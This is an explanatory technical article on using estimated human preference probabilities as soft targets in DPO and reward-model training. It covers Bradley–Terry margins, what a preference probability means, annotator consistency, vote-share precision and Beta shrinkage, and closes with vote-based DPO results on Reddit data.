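# Estimating human preference probabilities as soft training targets for language models

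## From yes-or-no preference labels to probabilities

Developers use preference training to adjust a language model towards the kind of answers people like, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. For the training data, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it, and picks the better response. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form of this data, in which each record holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, but not how close the choice was. To include that information, a soft target replaces the yes-or-no label during training with an estimate of the probability that people prefer one response to the other.

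For example, a prompt might be a child's question about why the sky is blue. Response A is three plain sentences, and response B is a full page on the scattering of light. Ten annotators read both, and seven choose A while three choose B.

When seven of ten annotators prefer response A to response B, developers usually store the result as a hard label, which names A as the preferred response and attaches no probability. The label would be the same if all ten annotators, or only six, had chosen A. A soft target of 0.7 preserves the split but not the number of votes, so seven out of ten looks the same as 700 out of 1,000, even though the larger sample gives a much more precise estimate. It also does not record who the three dissenters were or why they preferred B.

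Strictly, 0.7 is the vote share, the fraction of the annotators asked who chose A. A developer wants to know the preference probability, p, which is the probability that a person prefers one response to the other for the given prompt. Another ten annotators might have split six to four or eight to two with no change in p, so the vote share is only an estimate of p, written p̂, where the hat marks an estimate.

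Most developers never see how annotators split. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that some public preference datasets contain just two responses and a single label for each prompt. With only one annotator, the sky-blue pair would have had a 0.7 probability of being labeled A and a 0.3 probability of being labeled B. The data format for TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, also leaves out the split. Its documentation page, *DPO Trainer*, specifies a "chosen" and a "rejected" text with no field for a probability.

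### From votes to a reward score

To learn from comparisons, a training method needs a rule that connects the quality of two responses with the chance that people choose the one over the other. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), the reward, and assumes

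P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the reward margin, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it. A margin of zero gives a probability of 0.5.

The assumption restricts which preferences the model can represent. If people prefer A to B with probability 0.7, and B to a third response C with probability 0.7, the two margins add up and the model implies that people prefer A to C with probability 0.84. Real annotators may not vote that way, and if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their votes. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) writes the general case with an arbitrary increasing function in place of σ; the logistic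 function is the usual choice and the one that gives the simple formulas below.

Nobody can observe the scores directly, so developers train a reward model to supply them. This is commonly a copy of the language model that outputs a single number for each response. For a given pair, write q for the probability of A that the reward model's current margin implies, and t for the target: 1 for a hard label in favour of A, 0.7 for the soft target of the example. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss,

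loss = −[t log q + (1 − t) log(1 − q)],

averaged over all pairs, with natural logarithms. Under a hard label t is 1, the second term drops out, and −log q remains, which is the loss in standard descriptions of reward-model training.

With a soft target, both terms of the loss remain, and as q rises the first falls while the second grows. The slope of the loss with respect to q is −t/q + (1 − t)/(1 − q), which is zero exactly when q = t, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the target. If the target is the true preference probability p, solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the margin gives an ideal margin of log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.85 for p = 0.7 and 2.20 for p = 0.9. The ideal margin grows without limit as p approaches 1.

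| Predicted probability of A | Reward margin | Loss with hard label (t = 1) | Loss with soft target (t = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.105 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.010 | 1.389 |

Each training step changes the margin in proportion to t − q, the target minus the predicted probability. When the predicted probability is 0.9, the hard label of 1 gives a difference of 0.1 and still raises the margin, while the soft target of 0.7 gives −0.2 and lowers it. Under the hard label, the increases shrink as the margin grows but never reach zero.

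Hard labels do not always teach the model overconfidence. If the developer keeps all ten votes as separate records, seven for A and three for B, the average loss over them equals the soft-target loss with t = 0.7, so both have the same minimum. Something similar holds when only one person votes on each pair. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) shows that the loss on a pair, averaged over the votes that annotators might have cast, is lowest when the prediction equals the true preference probability. A single vote is therefore a noisy but unbiased target, and a reward model trained on many similar pairs can average out the noise. But a model large enough to memorise each pair separately will instead keep increasing each pair's margin in favour of whichever response got the vote.

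Unlike a single vote, a majority label introduces a bias that more pairs of the same kind cannot correct, because with enough annotators it sets the target to 1 for every pair on which p exceeds one half. A soft target therefore removes bias when it replaces a majority label and noise when it replaces a single vote.

### From the reward to the language model

The reward model only scores responses. To change what the language model writes, developers have traditionally used reinforcement learning: the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses with high scores. Left alone, this process finds responses unlike any that annotators ever compared, to which the reward model may give high scores for no good reason. Developers therefore add a penalty for leaving the reference model, the model as it stood before preference training. The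 training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the language model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that it writes response y to prompt x. The reference model is π₀. E is the average over prompts and over the responses that π writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It equals the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the responses that π writes. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀.

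This maximisation has an exact solution if the model can represent any distribution over responses. The best π multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. For the sky-blue pair, the odds of writing A rather than B are the reference model's odds times e^(margin/β), where the margin is A's reward minus B's. So the finished model depends on the size of the margin as well as its sign. Inflating the margin has the same effect on this pair as lowering β, which lets the model move further from the reference model.

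Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) turned this solution around. If the best model follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the best model, so a developer can skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly. Their method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It replaces the reward margin with

β [log(π(A | x)/π₀(A | x)) − log(π(B | x)/π₀(B | x))]

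and applies the cross-entropy loss from above with t = 1, A being the chosen response. A term that depends only on the prompt cancels in the subtraction. DPO spread quickly because it needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning, though Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on post-training, recalls that people needed until about the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that worked.

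An older edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for β. With a soft target of 0.7, the ideal margin of 0.85 requires the odds of A against B to rise, relative to the reference model, by a factor of (7/3)^(1/β). That is 5.4 at β = 0.5 and about 4,800 at β = 0.1. These factors apply to whole responses, whose probabilities are products over many tokens (words or pieces of words). Spread over 200 tokens, a factor of 4,800 comes to about 4 per cent per token. The loss constrains only the difference between the two responses, so the margin can widen because A becomes more likely or, as is typical according to Hugging Face, because B becomes less likely.

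When each pair has a single hard label, the chosen response's observed win rate is 1, so in theory no finite margin between the two responses minimises the DPO loss. Hu and colleagues derive that the optimal model then does not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β, even though the reference term is meant to keep the trained model near its starting point.

Real training runs do not reach that point, because developers stop after a limited number of steps and use other restraints such as weight decay, which keeps the model's parameters small. These restraints then provide much of the restraint that β was meant to provide, and Hu and colleagues prove that under them DPO and the reinforcement-learning objective can have different solutions. In a toy problem with three possible responses, they added the same penalty on large values to both methods. The two trained models were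 practically identical without the penalty and differed more as it grew.

A soft target strictly between 0 and 1 restores a finite optimum that depends on both β and the reference model. This is probably the cleanest theoretical argument for soft targets, and it holds even if the targets are inaccurate. But a developer who already stops training at a sensible point may gain little from having a finite optimum.

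### Where soft targets came from

The first version of soft targets for DPO used one number for the whole dataset. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues credit this method, conservative DPO, to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of the developers of DPO. They describe it as a weighted sum of the DPO loss for the recorded label and for its reverse. The weight on the reverse is the flip rate, the probability that a recorded label is wrong. Conservative DPO is a form of label smoothing, an older technique that replaces a classifier's targets of 1 with something like 0.9 to curb overfitting. With a flip rate of 0.1, a pair on which annotators split seven to three and a pair on which all ten agreed both get the target 0.9.

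*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives each pair of responses a soft preference label, which estimates the true preference probability, such as "a 70% chance" that one response is better. The paper names two ways to get this label, averaging several people's votes or computing it from a model's scores. Its experiments used only model scores because of the cost of collecting human votes. The researchers showed both responses to PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "(1)" and "(2)" as the better output, averaging over both orders of presentation.

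Soft targets could change little on the popular preference datasets, because PaLM 2-L's estimates clustered between 0.95 and 1, where a soft target is nearly the same as a hard label. The researchers had to construct new pairs to study more closely matched responses. The clustering may mean that the popular datasets contain few closely matched pairs, or that PaLM 2-L was overconfident. We can't tell which without human votes on the same pairs.

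### Four premises

The argument for soft targets is that hard labels discard information about how divided people are, and training should restore it. The argument depends on four premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

Hu and colleagues define a pair's preference probability over a population of evaluators, so its value depends on which population is meant. Ten paid annotators and ten children who asked about the sky might well have different values of p. A split vote can also come from unreliable labels rather than a difference in taste. *RE-PO*, a paper on training with such labels, lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and low-effort feedback among the sources of noise in large preference datasets. If the three votes for B came from people who skimmed the page, careful readers might almost always prefer A, and a target of 0.7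 would train the model to reproduce the skimmers' mistakes.

Developers must also be able to estimate the probability at an affordable cost. Ten votes on a pair cost about ten times as much as one, and existing data offer little help because each prompt appears only once or a few times, as Huang and colleagues observe. A reward model or a model judge (a language model that compares responses in place of a person) can cheaply assign a number to every pair. But *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that training towards a reward model's scores requires a reliable reward model, which developers must extract from the same kind of possibly noisy preference data.

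Even a perfect estimate helps only if the training loss uses it well. Cross-entropy brings the predicted probability to the target, but that may not give users better answers. If seven people in ten prefer the short explanation, a model that always gives the short one might serve them better than one that sometimes gives the long one. The 2024 experiments with soft preference labels partly support this concern. Conservative DPO was on average the best of three methods at predicting which response the AI rater preferred, but on most of the datasets its own answers did worse than those of ordinary DPO.

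Finally, the errors that remain in the estimates must do little harm. The bar is low, because a hard label is itself an estimate that always equals 1. On the sky-blue pair, it is off by 0.3 if the vote share is right. However, an error of a given size changes the ideal margin more when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. Estimating 0.65 where the truth is 0.7 lowers the margin by 0.23, while estimating 0.99 where the truth is 0.95 raises it by 1.65. Errors that point in different directions on different pairs can cancel over a large dataset, but a model judge biased towards long answers would shift its estimates towards the longer response on every pair, including response B in the sky-blue pair. More data of the same kind would only reinforce that bias.

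## What a preference probability is a probability of

An estimate can be too high or too low only relative to a true value. For the sky-blue pair, that value was supposed to be the probability that a person prefers the short answer, A, to the long one, B. That phrase has at least four meanings, which can give different probabilities for the same pair.

### Four readings of 0.7

"People prefer A with probability 0.7" most often refers to a population share, meaning that 70 per cent of some stated group would choose A. The group might be the developer's annotators, the adults of a country or the users of a product.

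The number can also describe a single person. If a father compared the two answers on many separate days, with no memory of his earlier choices, he might pick A 70 per cent of the time, which would be his repeat rate.

A probability of 0.7 can be read as a credence, or degree of belief. It is then how confident someone is that A is better by a fixed standard, such as factual accuracy or a company's written policy. A either is better by that standard or isn't, so the probability reflects only what that person doesn't know.

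Finally, 0.7 can represent strength of preference. The Bradley–Terry model converts a reward margin of 0.85 into a probability of 0.7, so a developer can treat the probability as a measure of how much better people find A than B. The probability then depends on the choice model as well as on the people. If the cumulative normal distribution replaced the logistic function, the same margin would give 0.80.

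The population share and the repeat rate are connected. If person i has repeat rate p_i, and a developer draws a person at random and asks them once, the probability of getting A is the average of p_i over the population. Votes estimate that average, and very different populations can have the same average.

### Cases that separate the readings

The table shows three imaginary populations, all with an average of 0.7. The agreement rate, the probability that two people drawn at random choose the same response, is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 in all three. The last column gives the probability that one randomly drawn person chooses the same response on two separate occasions.

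| Population | Two people agree | One person repeats the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 40% always choose A, 60% toss a coin | 0.58 | 0.70 |

If each annotator votes once, we can't distinguish these populations however many votes we collect on this pair, yet they call for different behaviour from the model. If 30 per cent of people firmly want the long answer, the model might do best to find out which kind of reader it has, but if everyone wavers, there are no separate groups to serve. In the last row, everyone who has a view prefers A, because all the votes for B come from annotators choosing at random.

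The Bradley–Terry margin of 0.85 describes each person in the wavering population, but in the firmly divided one, each person's own margin would be infinite in one direction or the other. The share of people who choose A can also misrepresent how strongly they prefer it when people agree. If A and B are identical except for one spelling mistake in B, nearly everyone will choose A, so the fitted margin will be large, although people may hardly care about the difference.

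Suppose that two responses give different doses of a medicine, and that seven of ten annotators choose the wrong dose because its explanation is more confident. The vote share for the wrong answer is 0.7, but the credence that this answer is right depends on how reliable the annotators are. Assume that each annotator independently picks the right dose with probability a, and that both doses looked equally plausible beforehand. Three votes on each side cancel, so the odds in favour of the majority's answer are (a/(1 − a))⁴. The credence is 0.97 if a is 0.7, and 0.84 if a is 0.6. If a is 0.4, as on a question that most people get wrong, the credence is 0.16. With a hundred votes split seventy to thirty, the share would still be 0.7, but the credence would be very close to 1 in the first two cases and very close to 0 in the third.

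The share can change when the mix of voters changes, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 90 per cent of parents and 40 per cent of physics students choose the short answer about the sky. The share is 0.70 if parents make up 60 per cent of the pool and students the rest, but 0.50 if parents make up only 20 per cent.

Real annotators differ in this way, though perhaps less dramatically. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Annotators with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. These traits alone explained only about 2 per cent of the variance in ratings, whereas features of the prompts explained 27 per cent. Using a different pool of annotators would therefore probably change most average ratings little, and would matter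 mainly for prompts near the line between harmful and harmless.

### What the annotators are there to do

The reading a developer needs depends on why annotators' choices should influence the model. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for these choices: extension, evidence and authority. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the reward-model procedure described in the previous section.

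Under extension, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who lack time to judge every pair. Coyne's example is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They also tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. A preference probability is then best read as a credence, so 0.7 means 70 per cent confidence that the designers would have picked A. Because disagreement among annotators is mostly noise around the designers' verdict in this case, Coyne thinks a hard label is usually sufficient and a vote share can mislead.

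When annotations serve as evidence, annotators supply information that the designers don't have. If the information concerns a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, the developer again needs a credence. Coyne thinks a hard label may be defensible here too, based on Condorcet's jury theorem. By that theorem, if independent voters are each right more often than not, the majority of a large group is almost certainly right. The theorem doesn't apply when most annotators are wrong, which is a good reason to choose expert annotators, as Coyne recommends.

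When a factual question has only a few votes, a credence calculated from both the votes and the annotators' known reliability could make a sensible soft target. Coyne's warning about vote shares on factual questions does not apply to such a credence.

Annotators' answers can also be evidence of what a community thinks, for instance about whether reproducing offensive words from popular songs is offensive. Here the developer wants to know the population share, and Coyne calls a hard label inappropriate. Low agreement between annotators is not a sign of bad data in this case, so removing annotators who disagree with the rest would distort the result.

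In the authority role, annotators' choices count because of who the annotators are. A random or representative group acts as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature" on questions that divide reasonable people, such as whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. Here too, the probability must be the share of a stated population that prefers a response, but that share does not determine what to do with a 70 to 30 split. Majority rule would turn the split into a hard label, while a soft target is closer to dividing power in proportion to votes. Coyne treats majority rule as a starting point and leaves the choice to further moral argument.

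The repeat rate matters for these roles only as a check on how well a single vote measures what the role requires. Strength of preference matters when the role is authority or evidence about a community, if one believes that a minority who care a great deal should sometimes outweigh a majority who barely care.

In practice, annotators may not know which role they have. Coyne cites the InstructGPT instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't specify whether annotators should apply company policy, their own judgement or the community's standards. If some annotators do each of these, the vote share combines answers to different questions and doesn't match what any of the three roles requires.

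### Asking the same people twice

Only asking people the same question again can show how consistent the individual judgments behind a vote share are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries. A model had written one answer with access to the participant's personal memories and the other without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response as before on 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent.

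The answer scale included "about the same", so the other 24 comparisons may include moves to a tie as well as reversals. If all 24 were reversals, the result would match people choosing a favoured response 80 per cent of the time on every pair, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Each participant judged answers to their own queries, so the experiment does not measure what share of a population prefers each answer, and the repeat rate cannot be compared with that share.

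Participants who had first called a response "much better" preferred it again 74 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for "slightly better". This fits the assumption behind the strength reading, that people choose less reliably when they care less. But the samples are small, and the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points even assuming the comparisons are independent. Because the slight preferences were less consistent, the researchers used only the 291 pairs with a "much better" verdict in their reward-model experiments. This makes the hard labels less noisy but discards the pairs for which a soft target would probably have made the most difference.

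People may be more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight annotators rated how similar pairs of responses were, and each rated three pairs again with the responses in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. They repeated the ratings in the same round, sometimes after only a dozen other items, so they may have remembered their first answers.

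Annotators can also waver within a single judgement. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice, which the researchers interpret as indecision, disagreed with others more often. Some of the disagreement between people therefore probably comes from each person's own uncertainty. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) also lists annotators' uncertainty, alongside genuine disagreement, as a source of varying labels.

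*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking an annotator's stability without repeating comparisons, by testing whether their choices form a consistent order. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has shown instability. The check is weak on a single set of three responses, though. Only two of the eight possible combinations of answers form a cycle like this, so someone choosing by coin toss would pass three times in four, compared with half the time on a repeated comparison.

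### Do the preferences exist?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many recorded judgements express no preference. They start from survey research, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question, asked at different times, were only weakly correlated. They call a response with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and from measurement artifacts, such as those caused by misreading the task.

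In the most widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice. The researchers therefore used PluriHarms and PRISM, the latter a dataset in which people score chatbot replies. Both datasets use scales of about 100 points, and neither analysis covers choices between two responses.

Researchers examining the PRISM dataset found 44 cases in which an annotator scored identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. But they selected only inconsistent cases, so these figures don't show how often annotators contradict themselves. The classification also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. On that basis, they counted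 all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

PluriHarms repeats no prompts, but some are close in meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be the same request in different words. An annotator's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One annotator rated two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor 100 and 0. The average ratings of those two versions differed by 15 points, so the wording shifted the group average as well as individual ratings. For the other two pairs, the averages differed by about a point or less.

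The paper's best-known result uses a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme by the average variance of that annotator's ratings in random sets of the same number of prompts. A ratio near 1 means the ratings vary about as much within the theme as across themes, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

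This ratio doesn't measure whether people give the same answer twice. PluriHarms deliberately includes requests of very different severity, so an annotator who separates mild from severe requests on the same topic will have high variance within that topic. Someone who rates everything about children as very harmful and everything about money as harmless would look more consistent.

Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on average, than those above it. To see how this affects labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flips the majority label on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

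According to the paper's appendix, 17 labels flip when only the more consistent half of the annotators votes, and 11 flip when only the less consistent half votes, compared with votes drawn from all annotators. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3 per cent, while the two counts together come to 18.7 per cent, so the published figure seems to be the sum of both. The filter also removes half of the annotators, much more than a few unreliable outliers.

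These flipped labels are good evidence that harm labels depend on who votes, but much weaker evidence that the excluded annotators had no preferences, because an annotator can be both lenient and sincere. Splitting the pool by any other trait that correlates with stricter ratings would probably also flip some labels near the threshold. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by their measure would improve a reward model.

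### The share of recorded choices

Even if many preferences are unstable, a developer can define the quantity to estimate by fixing the population, the exact wording and layout of the question, and the period in which people answer. Each person has some probability of choosing A under those conditions, which is 0.5 for someone who decides by tossing a coin. The quantity to estimate is the average of these probabilities across the population, and the share of a random sample that votes for A is an unbiased estimate of it.

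Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, are more pessimistic. They call the true preference distribution "idealized and inaccessible" and argue that more data is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty, partly because the same annotator may judge differently at different times. This is reasonable given that they define the true distribution as the one the user wants the model to align with. If the target is instead the share of recorded choices, it includes annotators' changes of mind within the chosen period, and more votes make the estimate more precise. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging several annotators' votes where they are available, but they treat the average as a possibly inaccurate estimate of the true distribution.

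Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say that an annotator who chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference, and that it can be defensible to train on it. But they object that the same number could come from people with no preference, or from features of the question that the model should not learn.

Coin tosses do little harm on a pair that nobody cares about, because they bring the soft target to 0.5. They do more damage when other annotators have real views. In the last row of the table, they reduce a unanimous preference for A among those annotators to 0.7. The question itself can also affect the share. A developer can balance out any advantage of appearing first by showing the responses in random order, though *Tracing How Annotators Think* found no such advantage among its annotators. The wording of the instructions is the same for everyone, so its effect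 remains and becomes part of what the share measures.

Defined as the share of recorded choices, a preference probability describes only how certain people answered a certain question during a certain period. It may not match what those people value or would choose on reflection. The eventual users are a different population, who ask in their own words and at a later date, so a developer who trains on the share needs a separate reason to think it applies to them. On factual questions, the developer also needs some evidence that the annotators tend to be right.

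Repeating a few questions would recover some of the lost information. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to an annotation budget of $5,000. Repeats would help to distinguish firm disagreement between annotators from wavering by individual annotators in the dataset as a whole, though not on each pair. They would not detect annotators who interpret the question differently but consistently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may give the same answer whenever a question is repeated.

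## Estimating the probability by counting votes

The most direct way to estimate the share of a population that prefers one response to another is to ask a random sample of that population and count the votes. The method needs no reward model, and ordinary sampling theory gives the size of its errors. However, several people have to read every pair of responses.

### How precise a vote share is

Suppose a developer draws m annotators at random and asks each of them separately about the same pair. Count a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0, so that a single vote has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent votes add up, so the sum of the votes has variance mp(1 − p). Dividing the sum by m gives the vote share and divides the variance by m². The square root of the result is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the vote share and p:

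standard error = √(p(1 − p)/m).

The table applies the formula to the sky-blue pair, assuming that p really is 0.7.

| Votes | Standard error | Unanimous | Even split | Majority for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 37% | – | 22% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 25% | 26% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| 84 | 0.05 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many votes. If the true probability is 0.7, a standard error of 0.05 takes 84 votes, and most estimates would still fall anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8. The same money would buy one vote on each of 84 pairs.

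Three votes can only produce a share of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. In the 37 per cent of cases where all three annotators agree, the soft target is identical to a hard label, and in about one in fourteen of those cases the label is B.

Developers can't compute the exact standard error, because they don't know p. If they use the vote share in place of p, three votes out of three for A give a standard error of zero. That can't be right, because even a pair with p = 0.37, on which most people prefer B, gets three votes for A about 5 per cent of the time.

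### What an agreement rate leaves open

Researchers often describe a dataset by how often two annotators agree. For a single pair of responses, this agreement rate is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)². The agreement rate of a whole dataset therefore depends only on the average of (p − 1/2)² over its pairs, and many different sets of probabilities have the same average.

An agreement rate of 73 per cent could mean that every pair has a favourite that people choose with probability 0.84, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. It could also mean that people are unanimous on 46 per cent of the pairs and choose either response with equal probability on the rest, since 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73. A soft target of 0.84 would be right for every favourite in the first case but for no response in the second.

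Two votes on each pair can't distinguish these datasets, and neither can three. The chance that three votes are unanimous is 1 − 3p(1 − p), which, like the agreement rate, depends only on the average of p(1 − p) across a dataset, so 59.5 per cent of pairs would be unanimous in both. Four votes can distinguish them, because the chance of an even split is 6p²(1 − p)². About 11 per cent of pairs would split evenly in the first dataset and 20 per cent in the second. Four votes still wouldn't be enough to classify every pair, because about 13 per cent of the pairs with four matching votes in the second dataset would be coin tosses.

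Two annotators who both choose at random agree half the time, so researchers often correct for chance. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (agreement rate − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the rate at which annotators would agree if they kept their overall frequencies of choosing A and B but ignored the content. If A and B are equally common, chance agreement is 0.5, and a 73 per cent agreement rate gives a kappa of 0.46. This kappa is the agreement rate on another scale, so it fits both imaginary datasets equally well.

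Kappa can also change even if everyone's preferences stay the same. If the developer always lists the favourite first, annotators choose "A" 84 per cent of the time in the first dataset. Chance agreement is then 0.73, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. Shuffling the order of the responses restores kappa to 0.46.

Real values are lower. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, two public datasets in which several people judged each pair. Its kappa is weighted to penalise large differences in strength of preference more than small ones, so we can't convert these values exactly into agreement rates. Unweighted kappas of the same size would correspond to agreement rates of 63 and 69 per cent for an evenly balanced choice between two responses.

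### Shrinking small samples towards one half

The agreement rate shows how far to trust a small number of votes, although it can't give the probability for a particular pair. Suppose one annotator has voted for A and we know nothing about the content of the two responses. Averaged over the dataset, the chance that a second annotator makes the same choice is the agreement rate. If that rate is 73 per cent, one vote justifies a soft target of 0.73 for the chosen response, rather than 1.

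For larger numbers of votes, a Bayesian estimate needs an assumption about how p varies from pair to pair before anyone votes. A common choice is the Beta(c, c) distribution, which is symmetric around one half. With c = 1, every value of p is equally likely. A smaller c puts more pairs near 0 and 1, and a larger c puts more near one half. After v₁ votes for A and v₂ for B, the average of the values that p might have, weighted by how plausible each now is, is

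p̂ = (v₁ + c)/(v₁ + v₂ + 2c).

The result is the same as adding c imaginary votes to each side. It has the smallest expected squared error if the assumed distribution is right. Cho, Park and Lee (2024) proposed using it as a soft target in *VPO*, and called the method vote-based preference optimization. The first three rows below show their examples, with c = 1.

| Votes for A and B | Vote share of A | Estimate with c = 1 |
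|---|---|---|
| 101 : 9 | 0.918 | 0.911 |
| 15 : 14 | 0.517 | 0.516 |
| 14 : 9 | 0.609 | 0.600 |
| 3 : 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 1 : 0 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

The estimate for a 14 to 9 vote is moderate mainly because the vote share is only 0.61. The imaginary votes barely change it, though they matter for pairs with a handful of votes. Cho and colleagues instead attribute the moderate estimate to the weak evidence from so few votes.

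With three votes and a true probability of 0.7, using c = 1 reduces the typical error from 0.26 to 0.18. If the true probability is 0.95, the same setting increases the error from 0.13 to 0.20, because it pulls a correct unanimous vote towards one half. A developer should therefore choose c to suit the dataset. Under the Beta assumption, the agreement rate is (c + 1)/(2c + 1), so c = 1 corresponds to 67 per cent agreement, and an agreement rate of 73 per cent gives c = 0.59.

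Even a well-chosen c does not capture the shape of the distribution. With c = 0.59, two votes against one give an estimate of 0.62. The best estimate would be 0.73 in the imaginary dataset where every favourite has a probability of 0.84. It would be exactly 0.5 in the one where pairs are either unanimous or coin tosses, because only coin tosses can produce a split vote there.

### Training on Reddit scores

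Cho and colleagues tested their method on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), a set of Reddit posts and their comments. They trained two older models, Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with those the same model gave before preference training. The test prompts were 360 Reddit posts and 805 general instructions from AlpacaFarm. The table gives win rates in per cent, using the better of two flip rates (0.1 and 0.3) for conservative DPO.

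| Model and prompts | DPO | Conservative DPO | DPO with vote-based targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Reddit | 52.9 ± 2.0 | 50.6 ± 2.1 | 53.4 ± 2.1 |
| Pythia, AlpacaFarm | 55.9 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 1.5 | 57.1 ± 1.5 |
| LLaMA, Reddit | 42.1 ± 2.2 | 48.4 ± 2.2 | 51.8 ± 2.2 |
| LLaMA, AlpacaFarm | 32.7 ± 1.5 | 52.1 ± 1.6 | 55.4 ± 1.6 |

The paper labels the margins as standard deviations. They are about as large as the variation expected from the choice of test prompts alone, so they probably don't include random variation between training runs.

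For Pythia, the gains over DPO are about 0.5 and 1 point, well within the margins of error. For LLaMA they are 10 and 23 points, but DPO had made LLaMA worse than it was before preference training, so almost any method that restrained DPO might have helped. Cho and colleagues found that LLaMA's reward margin kept growing under DPO and levelled off with vote-based targets. Conservative DPO, which uses the same target for every pair, also keeps the margin from growing without limit, and it came within 3.5 points of the vote-based targets on LLaMA. The best evidence in the table that the votes themselves helped is from AlpacaFarm, where Pythia scored 5.4 points higher with vote-based targets than with conservative DPO, about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference.

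The researchers also applied the vote-based targets to IPO, a variant of DPO whose loss already sets a finite target for the reward margin. The AlpacaFarm win rates changed little, from 56.4 to 56.5 per cent for Pythia and from 51.9 to 51.7 per cent for LLaMA. On Reddit posts, they rose by 3.9 points for Pythia and 0.8 points for LLaMA, with a standard error of about 3 points on each difference.

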